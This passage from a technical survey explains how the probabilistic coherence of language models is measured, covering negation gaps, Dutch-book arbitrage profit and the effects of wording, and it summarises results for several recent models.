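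Other rules combine negation with conjunction and disjunction. "It is not true that it will rain in both towns" and "at least one town will stay dry" describe the same outcomes, so they must have the same probability. The probabilities of "A and B" and "not (A and B)" must add up to 1, as with any claim and its negation.

With three or more claims, inclusion–exclusion no longer connects the probability of "all of them" directly to that of "at least one of them", so only the limits on these probabilities can be tested. Some of these limits are nearly useless as tests. The probability that three claims are all true must be at least the sum of their probabilities minus 2. If each has probability 0.6, this lower limit is −0.2, so any answer passes. In 84 per cent of the tests of this rule in JevBench, the lower limit was 0 or less. A high pass rate on such a rule is weak evidence that a model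 is coherent, so researchers should first count how many of their tests a model could fail.

Improving a model's consistency with one rule can also worsen its consistency with another. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) repeatedly adjusted forecasts from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to satisfy the negation rule. The average violation of that rule fell from 0.036 to 0.004, but the violation of inclusion–exclusion rose from 0.017 to 0.035.

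### One measure for any set of linked claims

Checking claims two at a time can miss an incoherence. Suppose three candidates are running in an election that only one can win, and a model gives each of them a probability of 0.5. Any two of these answers are coherent, because two candidates could each have an even chance. But all three add up to 1.5, and the total can't be more than 1 when only one candidate can win.

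A theorem of de Finetti makes it possible to check all the claims at once. It states that the probabilities someone gives to a finite list of claims can come from a single probability distribution if and only if no Dutch book (a set of bets that guarantees a profit against them) can be made from those probabilities. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that if a search of a model's answers therefore finds no guaranteed profit, no other test of coherence can find a fault in the same answers.

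Andrews and Sarkar carry out the search with a linear program, which is a method for finding the highest or lowest value of a quantity when all the relationships involved are linear. The steps are as follows:

1. List the rows of the truth table, leaving out any that are impossible.
2. For each claim i and row j, set M_ij to 1 if the claim is true in that row and 0 if it is false.
3. Let the bettor choose a stake b_i on each claim, positive to buy tickets and negative to sell them. At the model's price p_i, the bet brings in b_i × (M_ij − p_i) in row j.
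4. Limit the total stake to one unit, counting purchases and sales alike.
5. Find the stakes that make the bettor's profit in the worst row as large as possible.

In symbols,

arbitrage profit = max over b of min over j of Σ_i b_i (M_ij − p_i), where Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1.

A negation pair is the simplest case. Suppose a model gives a claim probability 0.7 and its negation 0.5. A bettor sells the model a $1 ticket on each, receives $1.20 and pays out exactly $1. Each ticket that pays $1 counts as one unit, whatever its price, so the sure profit of $0.20 on two tickets is 0.1 per unit. In the stock-return example given earlier, the bettor made 3.3 cents on three tickets, so the arbitrage profit is about 0.011 per unit.

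The nearest coherent answers to the model's 0.7 and 0.5 are 0.6 and 0.4, where "nearest" means that the largest change to any one answer is as small as possible. Here each answer changes by 0.1, which equals the arbitrage profit. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the arbitrage profit always equals the largest change needed to reach the nearest coherent set.

One half of the proof uses only averages. If the true chances match some coherent set of probabilities, with q_i for claim i, the bettor's average profit is Σ_i b_i (q_i − p_i). Since the stakes add up to at most one unit, this average can't exceed the largest difference between q_i and p_i on any claim. A guaranteed profit can't exceed the average, so it can't exceed that difference either. This holds for every coherent set, including the nearest one.

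The other half shows that the bettor can earn that much. It uses a game in which an opponent chooses the probabilities of the rows and the bettor chooses the stakes. If the opponent goes first, the bettor's best response is to put the whole stake on the claim whose price is furthest from its true chance. The profit is then that difference, so the opponent chooses the coherent set nearest to the model's answers. By the minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory, the bettor can do equally well by going first, which means finding stakes that earn at least this much whichever row is true.

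In the election example, the nearest coherent answers are one third each, so the arbitrage profit is one sixth. In the example of the two towns, the arbitrage profit is zero. The larger of the errors in the two independence equations is still an upper limit on the arbitrage profit for the four claims, because the values the equations predict for "and" and "or" are coherent with p(A) and p(B).

The proof also shows how much incoherence rounding can cause. Rounding moves each coherent probability by at most half the rounding interval, so the resulting arbitrage profit can't exceed that amount. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, so the limit is 0.00005. For a model that rounds to the nearest 5 per cent, the limit is 0.025.

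Arbitrage profits are comparable only when the claims are the same. Adding a claim to the list can increase the profit but never reduce it, so a longer list tends to make any model look worse. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) defines incoherence more generally as the smallest distance to a coherent set, without specifying the type of distance. The score also depends on the measure. For the answers 0.7 and 0.5, the negation gap is 0.2, the arbitrage profit is 0.1, and one of the paper's squared distances is 0.04.

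### Models that give the same answer to everything

A model can score well by ignoring the question. The table shows the scores of several such strategies. The last row gives average errors for a model that answers every question with a random number between 0 and 1.

| Answer to every question | Negation gap | Error on "and" equation | Error on "or" equation | Inclusion–exclusion and Fréchet bounds |
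|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | passes |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.09 | passes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | passes |
| random | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.36 | usually fails |

A model that always answers 0.5 passes the negation test. It fails the two independence equations, but this does not show incoherence, because its answers are coherent for two claims that are always both true or both false. A model that always answers 1 passes the tests for "and" and "or" and fails only the negation test. A score for one connective therefore needs to be read alongside the scores for the others.

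More closely linked questions can reveal that a model gives the same answer every time. In Hess and Levine's example, every day counts as either warm or cold, so the probabilities of "warm and rainy" and "cold and rainy" must add up to the probability of "rainy". A model that answers 0.5 to all three fails this test because the first two add up to 1.

Even a large set of questions doesn't fully solve the problem. Feng ran a program that ignores its input and gives every possible answer the same probability. It scored 89.4 out of 100 for coherence, higher than all 21 models tested, although its accuracy of 39.8 per cent was no better than guessing. It satisfied 41 of the 50 rules and failed the nine where the right answer depends on what the options mean, such as the rule that merging two options should add their probabilities.

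The remedy is to report accuracy alongside coherence, preferably with a measure that uses the probabilities themselves, such as the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, with a true claim counted as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better, and always answering 0.5 to yes/no questions gives 0.25. The share of correct answers is not enough on its own, because raising the temperature flattens the probabilities and moves the coherence score towards that of the program that ignores its input, without changing that share. The Brier score gets worse once the probabilities are flatter than the evidence justifies.

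### Models that refuse to commit

Some negation tests count only one kind of error. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, gave models a set of premises and asked whether a claim follows from them, then whether its negation does. They defined the violation as

max(0, p(A) + p(not A) − 1),

where p(A) is the probability of answering "yes" to the first question and p(not A) the probability of answering "yes" to the second. Only a total above 1 counts as a violation. This is reasonable for their questions, because premises can leave a claim undecided, and the right answer to both questions is then "no". But a model that always answers "no" never commits a violation. The model with the fewest violations, Qwen2.5-3B, had an average total of only 0.115.

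To detect this, they report the total as a commitment score. They also label a claim "true" if p(A) is at least 0.6 and exceeds p(not A) by at least 0.1, "false" if the reverse holds, and "uncertain" otherwise. Coverage is the share of claims labeled "true" or "false", and accuracy is the share of those labels that are correct. An abstract from the same year, *Commitment-Aware Axiomatic Coherence*, also recommends reporting coherence and commitment together.

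The commitment score doesn't catch every evasive model. A model that answers 0.5 to both questions has a total of 1, which looks like full commitment with no violation. Coverage is more useful because it is zero for this model. However, a model should be uncertain when the premises don't settle the matter, so low coverage is a fault only if the model also fails to commit on claims that the premises do settle.

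The problem is smaller when the model is asked whether a claim is true instead of whether it follows from premises. Either the claim or its negation must be true, so a total below 1 is also an error, and the ordinary negation gap includes it. A total of 0.115, for example, would give a gap of 0.885. The correct measure therefore depends on how the question is worded.

Another approach is to penalise indecision directly. Hess and Levine discuss a formula from earlier work by Burns and colleagues for training probes:

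(p(A) + p(not A) − 1)² + min(p(A), p(not A))²

The first term penalises incoherence. The second is smallest when one of the two probabilities is close to 0. That helps to find a probe that separates true statements from false ones, but it would be a poor way to score a model's beliefs. A model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to both heads and tails for a fair coin would get a penalty of 0.25, even though those probabilities are correct.

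### Very confident answers

A more confident model can look more coherent without handling "not" any better. If a model gives true claims a probability of at least 0.95 and their negations at most 0.05, its negation gap can't exceed 0.05, whatever the exact values.

One remedy is to measure the gap in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. For a coherent pair, the log-odds of the claim and its negation add up to 0, so Li and colleagues use the distance of this sum from 0 as a second measure of violation. For example, probabilities of 0.55 for a claim and 0.55 for its negation give a negation gap of 0.1, as do probabilities of 0.98 and 0.12. In log-odds, the first pair is off by 0.40 and the second by 1.90.

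This measure, however, exaggerates small errors when probabilities are extreme. The pair 0.999 and 0.01 is off by 2.31 in log-odds, although the two numbers add up to 1.009. Li and colleagues reduce this effect by raising probabilities below 0.01 to 0.01 and lowering those above 0.99 to 0.99. The result then depends on the limits used. When they moved the limits to 0.05 and 0.95, the difference between the two systems they compared fell from 1.74 to 1.24.

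They consider a different check more reliable. To compare two models, they keep only the pairs where the models' probabilities for the original claim are within 0.10 of each other. Any remaining difference in the negation gap can't be due to one model being more confident about those claims.

### Repeated answers, rewording and double negatives

Random variation in a model's answers makes the model look less coherent than it is. The test takes absolute values, so errors of +0.1 on one pair and −0.1 on another don't cancel. In the earlier example with sixteen samples per question, the perfectly coherent model would have an average negation gap of about 0.13.

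Li and colleagues estimate the size of this effect by asking every question twice. If the two answers about a claim are s and s′, and the two about its negation are n and n′, the noise floor is the average of

|(s − s′) + (n − n′)| / √2.

The differences between repeats reflect only noise. Dividing them by √2 corrects for the extra variation that comes from subtracting one noisy measurement from another. The correction is exact if the noise is independent and normally distributed. A negation gap is evidence of incoherence only if it is clearly above this noise floor. For Jev, the gap was about five times the floor.

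Averaging several answers before computing the score also reduces noise. The arbitrage profit for the averaged answers can't exceed the average profit for the separate sets of answers, because the average of several coherent sets is itself coherent. Averaging helps little when a model's answers hardly vary. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, each question five times. All five answers were identical in 95 per cent of cases, and averaging reduced the arbitrage profit only slightly.

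To measure sensitivity to wording, researchers need to ask about the same claim in two ways without adding a "not", rather than repeat the same question. Instead of such paraphrases, Li and colleagues' questions include two descriptions of the same outcome. Exactly one of three labels applies, so "the label is not X" means the same as "the label is either Y or Z". Jev's probabilities for these two descriptions differed by 0.060 on average, nearly as much as its negation gap of 0.064.

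Results also depend on how a question expresses negation. Feng compared negations written in ordinary English with ones made from a template, for instance by repeating the original question and asking whether it would be false to answer "yes". Averaged over the 21 models, the probabilities of a claim and its ordinary negation added up to within 0.05 of 1 in 42 per cent of tests. With the template, this fell to 7 per cent. A study that used only the template would measure both how well models understand negation and how well they handle awkward wording.

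Writing negations in natural wording is also risky, because an opposite is not always a negation. "The coffee is hot" and "the coffee is cold" can both be false, so their probabilities may add up to less than 1. Feng had language models check all 1,697 proposed rewrites, including paraphrases and translations, for changes in meaning, and the models rejected more than half.

A model that handles simpler negations well might still misread double negatives. One of Li and colleagues' tasks included the label "contradiction", which already means that a statement conflicts with the text, so "the label is not contradiction" is a double negative. They therefore repeated the comparison without such labels. They also asked "Is it true that the label is not X?" rather than "Is the label not X?", because English speakers can take the second question as a suggestion that the label is X.

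### How to report the errors

An average negation gap of 0.1 could mean that every pair is off by 0.1, or that one pair in nine is off by 0.9 and the rest are perfect. The second pattern is likely when a model writes only 0.05 or 0.95. Li and colleagues therefore also report the share of pairs where both answers are on the same side of 0.5. For such a pair, software that accepts any claim above 0.5 would accept both the claim and its negation, or reject both. Li and colleagues also report the signed average of p(A) + p(not A) − 1, which is positive if the model leans towards "yes" across the two questions and negative if it leans towards "no".

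Pass rates depend on how large an error the researchers allow. The results of Dies and colleagues suggest that almost no model would pass if the probabilities had to match exactly. Feng allows an error of 0.05. The ranking of the 21 models hardly changes for any limit between 0.03 and 0.1, but with a limit of 0.2 one model rises 15 places. Researchers can avoid choosing a limit by reporting the size of the errors.

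### A short recipe

A sound test of "not", "and" and "or" can follow these steps:

1. Choose claims whose logical relationships are certain, and include some that the model is unsure about. Ask whether each claim is true, in a separate conversation. Keep the instructions and any assigned role the same throughout, since, as Andrews notes, answers given in different roles need not agree.
2. For each pair of claims, ask about A, B, "not A", "A and B", "A or B" and "A and not B". The last of these exposes a model that answers 0.5 to everything.
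3. Use at least two wordings of each claim and each negation, and have someone check that they mean the same. Leave out double negatives or analyse them separately.
4. Ask every question at least twice to measure the noise.
5. Compute the negation gap, the error in inclusion–exclusion and any violation of the Fréchet bounds, then the arbitrage profit for the whole set. Use the independence equations only if there is a good reason to think the claims are unrelated.
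6. Compare the errors with the noise floor, with the differences between paraphrases, and with the scores of constant and random answers.
7. Report accuracy and the Brier score for the same questions. When comparing models, repeat the comparison on claims to which they give similar probabilities.

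## How current models do on negation and true/false questions

In September 2026, Li and colleagues asked two systems the same 1,600 questions and checked whether the answers were logically consistent. The systems were Jev, which TypeSafe had released that month, and Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model released in August.

The questions concern 160 items, each with a text and three labels, exactly one of which applies. In 100 items, the text is a pair of sentences, and the labels are "entailment" (the first sentence makes the second definitely true), "contradiction" (it makes the second definitely false) and "neutral" (it does neither). In the other 60, the text comes from a medical abstract without its conclusion, and the labels are "yes", "no" and "maybe", depending on which answer to a research question the evidence supports. Many of the sentence pairs are unclear even to people. For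 one pair about screening emergency patients for substance abuse, 60 of 100 readers chose "contradiction", 37 "neutral" and 3 "entailment".

For each of the three labels X, Li and colleagues asked whether the label is X, whether it is not X, and whether it is either of the other two. They also asked a tenth question, which label applies. They sent each question in a separate request, so neither system had access to its earlier answers. The first two questions for each label differ only by the word "not" and form 480 negation pairs in total.

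### A statement and its negation

Li and colleagues measured Qwen's degrees of belief both from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token and from probabilities the model wrote out.

| | Jev | Qwen, yes/no readout | Qwen, written probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average negation gap | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average of p(A) + p(not A) − 1 | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs with a gap above 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
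| Pairs with "yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Qwen's yes/no readout rejects both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Its written probabilities tend to err toward accepting both. Errors above 0.1 are less common than in Jev's written probabilities, but they are larger because Qwen mostly writes 0.05 or 0.95.

Both systems did better than guessing, which would be right for about a third of items. The label with the highest yes/no probability matched the reference label in 63.8 per cent of items for Jev and 56.3 per cent for Qwen.

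Differences in confidence don't explain why Qwen's yes/no answers are so much less coherent than Jev's. On the 253 pairs where the two systems gave the original statement similar probabilities, the average gap was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen. The difference of 0.229 is the same as in the full sample.

Double negatives don't explain it either. Qwen did best on the labels whose negation is a double negative, "contradiction" and the medical label "negative". Without them, its average gap rises to 0.385, while Jev's falls slightly to 0.057.

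Random variation alone would produce a gap of only about 0.006 for Qwen and 0.013 for Jev. Averaging Jev's two answers to each question lowers its gap only from 0.064 to 0.063, so its incoherence is small but not just random variation.

The two systems also differ in where their gaps are large. Jev's average gap is 0.142 where its answer about the label is close to 0.5 and only 0.018 where it is close to 0 or 1. This pattern is relatively harmless, since the larger gaps are in cases that a careful user would treat as doubtful anyway. Qwen's yes/no readout has a gap of 0.272 even where it is most confident. In many of these pairs, it gives "the label is X" a probability near 0 without giving "the label is not X" a probability near 1.

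### The same event without the word "not"

Exactly one of the three labels applies, so "the label is not X" and "the label is either Y or Z" describe the same event. If the word "not" caused Qwen's trouble, the second wording should help. Li and colleagues could check this without knowing the right answers, because in a coherent set of answers the probabilities of the three labels add up to 1 and so average one third. The average probability must then be two thirds for the three negated statements, and also for the three "or" statements.

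| Question | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, yes/no readout | Qwen, written probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the label X? | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
| Is it not X? | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
| Is it either Y or Z? | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 | no data |

Qwen's yes/no readout is further below the coherent average with "or" than with "not". Part of this difference comes from questions where the model was quite likely to write something other than "yes" or "no". Without those questions, the average gap between a statement and its "or" counterpart is 0.278, close to the 0.293 for "not". The two wordings therefore do about equally badly, except with the label "affirmative", which stands for a yes in the medical items, where "not" did worse.

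Li and colleagues conclude that Qwen's readout is too low mainly for statements that rule out a single label. The averages could also be explained more simply by a general lean towards "no". In all three rows, Qwen's yes/no figure is between 65 and 75 per cent of the coherent value, which is roughly what such a lean would produce. But it can't fully explain the results, because its size differs greatly between labels. For "entailment", Qwen gives on average 0.11 to the statement and 0.42 to its negation, a total of 0.53 when it should be 1. For "contradiction", the average gap is only 0.105.

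Jev errs mainly on the plain statements. When Li and colleagues asked about the three labels separately, Jev's probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, and the sum exceeded 1 for 159 of the 160 items. Its probabilities for the negated statements are almost exactly right on average. A test that used only negation pairs would have revealed the error, but researchers might have wrongly attributed it to the negated statements.

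### Claims of uncertain truth

Li and colleagues' questions come with a text that contains the evidence. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) instead used claims of uncertain truth that a model must assess from its training. One is that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. GPT-4o generated the claims and their negations, and the researchers checked them by hand, which left 517 claims. The main test used 100 of these for GPT-4o and 400 for the other models.

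The seven models date from late 2023 and 2024, and each gave probabilities in three ways. In the first, the model wrote only a number. In the second, the prompt also told it to think step by step. Freedman and Toni averaged five replies for each of these two methods. In the third, the model wrote arguments for and against the claim, then arguments for and against each of those, and rated their strength. A formula then combined the ratings into a probability. The table shows the share of pairs with a negation gap above 0.1.

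| Model | Number only | Step by step | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94% | 93% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 82% | 74% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 78% | 79% | 78% |
| Gemma 7B | 66% | 62% | 84% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 85% | 72% |
| GPT-4o mini | 53% | 53% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 56% | 61% |

Changing the method helps some models and harms others, and the average stays between 71 and 73 per cent. For the two OpenAI models, Freedman and Toni also weighted the numbers the model might have written by their token probabilities. This left 55 per cent of GPT-4o mini's pairs and 58 per cent of GPT-4o's above the limit. Because the inconsistency persists across so many ways of asking for a probability, it is hard to attribute it to any one of them. The prompt may have contributed, since its instructions encouraged moderate probabilities when a model was unsure, and answering 60 per cent to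 both a claim and its negation follows that advice. The five public models were also compressed to four bits per weight, which may have made them less consistent.

### GPT-5 and people

Imannezhad and colleagues found almost none of this incoherence in GPT-5. They repeated an experiment from shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, in which people had judged how likely Donald Trump and Joe Biden were to win various states. In a separate session for each of 553 participants, they told GPT-5 the person's age, gender, education and home state, then asked it the same 78 questions. When people's probabilities for the two candidates in a state were added together, the sum differed from 1 by 0.248 on average, even though people gave the two answers close together. For GPT-5, the difference was practically zero.

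Any two states have four possible combinations of winners, whose probabilities must also add up to 1. GPT-5's total was off by 0.001 on average. People's totals were off by 1.25 on average, so some must have been above 2. People also rated "A and B" as more likely than one of its parts in 58.5 per cent of judgments, about three times as often as GPT-5. The figures for rating "A or B" as less likely than one of its parts were nearly the same.

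GPT-5 had probably learned who won in 2020, which might have made the task easier. Imannezhad and colleagues therefore ran 100 sessions about the 2028 election with unnamed candidates, and the probabilities for the two parties still added up almost perfectly. Other possible explanations for part of the gap between GPT-5's result and Qwen's are harder to rule out. GPT-5's questions had no explicit "not", and it could see its recent answers. It also reasoned before answering, which Li and colleagues had prevented Qwen from doing.

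*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compares the percentages that 19 models and human respondents attach to pairs of words such as "likely" and "unlikely". The models' pairs consistently came closer than people's to adding up to 100. No axiom of probability requires this, because "likely" might mean 70 per cent or more and "unlikely" 20 per cent or less. The result therefore concerns the meaning of words rather than the coherence of beliefs.

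### Fact-checking

Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024) compared true/false answers in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, whereas the tests so far compare probabilities. They took facts from knowledge graphs, which are databases that store each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and supplied relevant entries with each question. A model was consistent on "A and B" if its answer matched what the truth table gives for its separate answers to A and B. They judged "or" and "not" the same way.

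The main experiments used versions of Llama 2, from July 2023, and Gemma 2B, from February 2024. Average consistency rose from 0.74 to 0.88 after fine-tuning. Other experiments used the larger Llama 2 70B and GPT-4o.

These scores are weak evidence of how models handle the word "not". In the main experiments, Ghosh and colleagues negated a fact by replacing its object, so "she was born in Rome" served as the negation of "she was born in Paris". A model that rejects both sentences counts as inconsistent, although both can be false. Only a supplementary test used sentences with an actual negation. The truth table is also a strict standard for yes/no answers when facts are uncertain. Someone who gives two unrelated claims, A and B, a probability of 0.6 each should accept both but reject "A and B", which has a probability of 0.36. The database entries in the prompt reduce this problem, but they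 also make the test measure reading as much as stored knowledge.

In an example that the survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) credits to Ghosh and colleagues, Llama 2 70B answered yes to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?". The two answers don't necessarily contradict each other, because an English speaker can answer the second question with "yes" and mean that an albatross is an organism.

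### "False", "incorrect" and "not correct"

In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) measured how much such wording matters. They gave 29 models short premises (for example, that Savir must be at a party) and asked whether a conclusion follows (for example, that Savir will probably be there). They worded each question in five positive and five negative forms, and turned reasoning off or to its lowest setting where the model allowed it. The table shows the models' combined accuracy.

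| Positive form | Accuracy | Negative form | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true that …? | 71.0% | Is it false that …? | 58.4% |
| Is it correct that …? | 69.9% | Is it incorrect that …? | 56.0% |
| Is it valid to conclude that …? | 67.6% | Is it invalid to conclude that …? | 48.8% |
| Is it probable that …? | 71.4% | Is it not probable that …? | 56.5% |
| Does it follow that …? | 67.7% | Does it not follow that …? | 29.2% |

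Hasan and colleagues then added the questions "Is it not correct that …?" and "Is it not valid to conclude that …?". Accuracy was 52.3 per cent with "incorrect" and "invalid" but 33.6 per cent with "not correct" and "not valid". Some of the strongest models fell furthest, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 78.5 to 17.5 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.7, from 78.1 to 20.8 per cent.

Sonnet 4.6's accuracy of 17.5 per cent on yes/no questions is far below guessing, so it can't simply have been confused. Hasan and colleagues note that "Is it not correct that …?" can sound like a request for agreement. If it means the same as "Is it correct that …?", every answer they marked wrong becomes right, and Sonnet 4.6 scores about 82 per cent, slightly better than with "incorrect". Similarly, if "Does it not follow that …?" means "Does it follow that …?", the models together would score between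 67 and 68 per cent, allowing for the roughly 3 per cent of all answers that were neither yes nor no. They score the same on "Does it follow that …?" itself. The low scores therefore reflect an ambiguity in English and are not evidence that strong models cannot process "not".

The answer key is another problem. Suppose the premise is that Savir might be at the party, and the question is whether it is false that Savir will probably be there. The answer in the key is "yes", because "might" doesn't imply "probably". But "might" doesn't rule out "probably" either, so a careful reader could answer "no" whether the question says "false" or "true". Opus 4.7 mostly did this. When the conclusion didn't follow from the premise, its answers matched the key on 87 per cent of the positive questions and 25 per cent of the negative ones.

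Asking whether a conclusion is valid avoids this difficulty. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with public weights, scored 100 per cent (rounded) on questions worded this way, compared with 85 per cent with "true" and "false". But GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the clearer wording, scoring 63 per cent with "valid" and "invalid" and 85 per cent with "true" and "false".

Many weaker models do badly even on questions without negation. Qwen3 0.6B answered "yes" to nearly everything, so on positive questions it was right 99.7 per cent of the time when the answer was "yes" and 3 per cent of the time when it was "no". Only 10 of the 29 models did better than guessing on both kinds of positive question. Some of the others were biased towards "yes" and some towards "no", which fits poorly with Braun's conclusion that models in general are biased towards "no". A model with such a bias will fail any negation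 test, regardless of what it has learned about the word "not".

### Model, readout or wording

Much of Qwen3.8-27B's incoherence comes from how its probabilities are read out. With the same weights and questions, its probabilities for a statement and its negation summed to well under 1 when Li and colleagues read them from the first token, and to more than 1 when the model wrote them down. Asking the model which of the three labels applies gave probabilities that differed from the yes/no ones by 0.131 on average. Scaling the yes/no probabilities to add up to 1 only reduced this difference to 0.085, so a simple correction for a lean towards "no" would not make the formats agree. Jev's probabilities also differ between formats, by 0.091. Li and colleagues advise against mixing probabilities from different kinds of question in one decision.

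Wording explains most of the errors strong models make on "Is it not correct that …?" questions, and it may explain some of Jev's remaining gap. The fixed habits of small models come from the models themselves, because they also appear in positive questions and across many topics. Most of the incoherence that Freedman and Toni found also comes from the model, since it persisted through every method they tried.

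Newer models seem to handle negation better, but the two figures that suggest this come from different tasks. GPT-4o's written probabilities had a gap above 0.1 in 59 per cent of pairs, compared with 12 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B, a much more recent model. Freedman and Toni asked about open questions of fact, while Li and colleagues supplied a text and three labels. GPT-5's near-perfect sums don't test this either, because its questions never contained the word "not". A fair comparison would give old and new models the same claims and explicit negations in separate conversations, with reasoning turned on for the models that support it.

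## How current models do on conjunctions, disjunctions and larger sets of linked claims

In 2024, Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of future events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. For each pair, they asked separately for the probabilities of A, B, "A and B", "A or B", "A and not B" and "B and not A". They then combined the answers into sums that equal zero for any coherent forecaster, such as

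p(A) + p(B and not A) − p(A or B).

The models' sums deviated from zero in the same pattern as people's. Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms, such as inclusion–exclusion, averaged close to zero. Sums with one more plus term than minus terms, like the one above, were too high, and those with two more were even further off.

A pull towards 0.5 would produce this pattern of errors, which were smaller in the larger models. Suppose the coherent probabilities are 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.1 for both, 0.6 for at least one and 0.2 for "B and not A", but a model moves every answer a fifth of the way towards 0.5. The sum above becomes 0.42 + 0.26 − 0.58 = 0.10. Inclusion–exclusion still holds, because 0.42 + 0.34 and 0.18 + 0.58 both equal 0.76, and the probabilities of a claim and its negation still add up to 1. A model can therefore pass both tests and still be incoherent. Zhu and Griffiths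 suggest that models, like people, combine limited evidence about an event with a prior expectation of middling probabilities, though random noise in the judgments would explain the pattern equally well.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* widened the test to ten rules and to questions from prediction markets and news articles. It counted a failure when the answers were at least as incoherent as giving a claim a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. On market questions, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed inclusion–exclusion 65 per cent of the time, the limits on "or" 48 per cent and the limits on "and" 24 per cent. It did worse on "or" than on "and" even though the axioms allow equally wide ranges for both. It failed the negation rule 58 per cent of the time, but it also gave clearly different answers to two wordings of the same question 56 per cent of the time, so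 most of its negation failures may have come from sensitivity to wording.

### Fourteen questions about one stock

Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen models in September 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They chose two stocks on each of 50 dates in late 2025, which gave 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, they showed the model the previous 60 daily returns and asked about the next day's. They divided returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations, and asked about combinations of ranges, such as "between −1 and 1" or "not below −1". They used every combination except none of the ranges, which is impossible, and all four, which is certain. This gave 2⁴ − 2 = 14 questions, and they asked each in a separate session.

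The average arbitrage profit on all fourteen answers ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B's answers were therefore typically within about 0.2 percentage points of coherent ones, while Mistral Small 3.2's were about 20 points away. The stock-return example given earlier had a profit of 0.011, which is about five times the best model's average and about an eighteenth of the worst model's.

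Accuracy varied much less than coherence. Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, probably because nobody can predict a single day's return well. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster that ignored the history and always gave the curve's probabilities would score about 0.205, near the middle of that range. Arbitrage profit, the measure of coherence, differed clearly in 101 of the 105 pairs of models, while Brier scores differed clearly in only 32.

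### More links, and remarks that should not matter

Andrews and Sarkar then added questions about two stocks at once, such as whether both returns will be below −1. The arbitrage profit for GPT-OSS-120B rose by 0.0024, an increase larger than its original average. Part of this increase comes automatically from having more claims, so they also compared sets of equal size. Each set contained the four ranges for stock A and four conjunctions of the form "A is in this range and B is in that one". In a linked set, all four conjunctions used the same range for A, so their probabilities had to add up to that range's probability. In a dispersed set, each conjunction used a different range for A, and its probability only had to be no higher than that range's.

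Profit was higher on the linked sets by 0.0010 on average, and by 0.0021 in a similar comparison over two days. The model saw each question on its own, so the difference doesn't mean that linked questions confuse it. A linked set imposes one more equation, so answers of the same quality can be inconsistent in one more way. A test with few links will therefore understate how incoherent a model is.

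Changes to the prompt had larger effects. When the prompt included a remark from the person asking, GPT-OSS-120B usually became less coherent, even if they only mentioned drinking coffee that morning. The two remarks that reduced coherence most were "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and a statement of a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent. Some remarks raised the arbitrage profit tenfold.

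A small shift is enough to do this. If the 70 per cent remark moved every answer a tenth of the way towards 0.7, an event with probability 0.4 would get 0.43 and its complement 0.61. These add up to 1.04, which gives an arbitrage profit of 0.02, about ten times the model's usual average. Both answers would rise, whereas coherence requires one to fall when the other rises.

Relevant information didn't reliably help either. Coherence improved when the prompt included how often past returns had fallen in each range. It worsened when the model was told to count them itself, or when the prompt included a news headline about the company. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about returns two, five and ten years ahead, the profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, roughly four times the average for next-day returns.

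### Asking separately or together

GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence nearly disappeared when one prompt contained all fourteen questions, and the remainder was about as large as rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also reduced incoherence, but pairing events with no such simple relationship increased it.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) made the same comparison in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, using forecasts about politics, business and technology. They tested three rules, with ten scenarios for each. The rules were that the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1, that two wordings of a claim must get the same probability, and that a stricter claim can't be more probable than a looser one. When the questions were asked in separate conversations, the failure rate was above half for almost every combination of model and rule. When the model had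 its earlier answers in the conversation, failures fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

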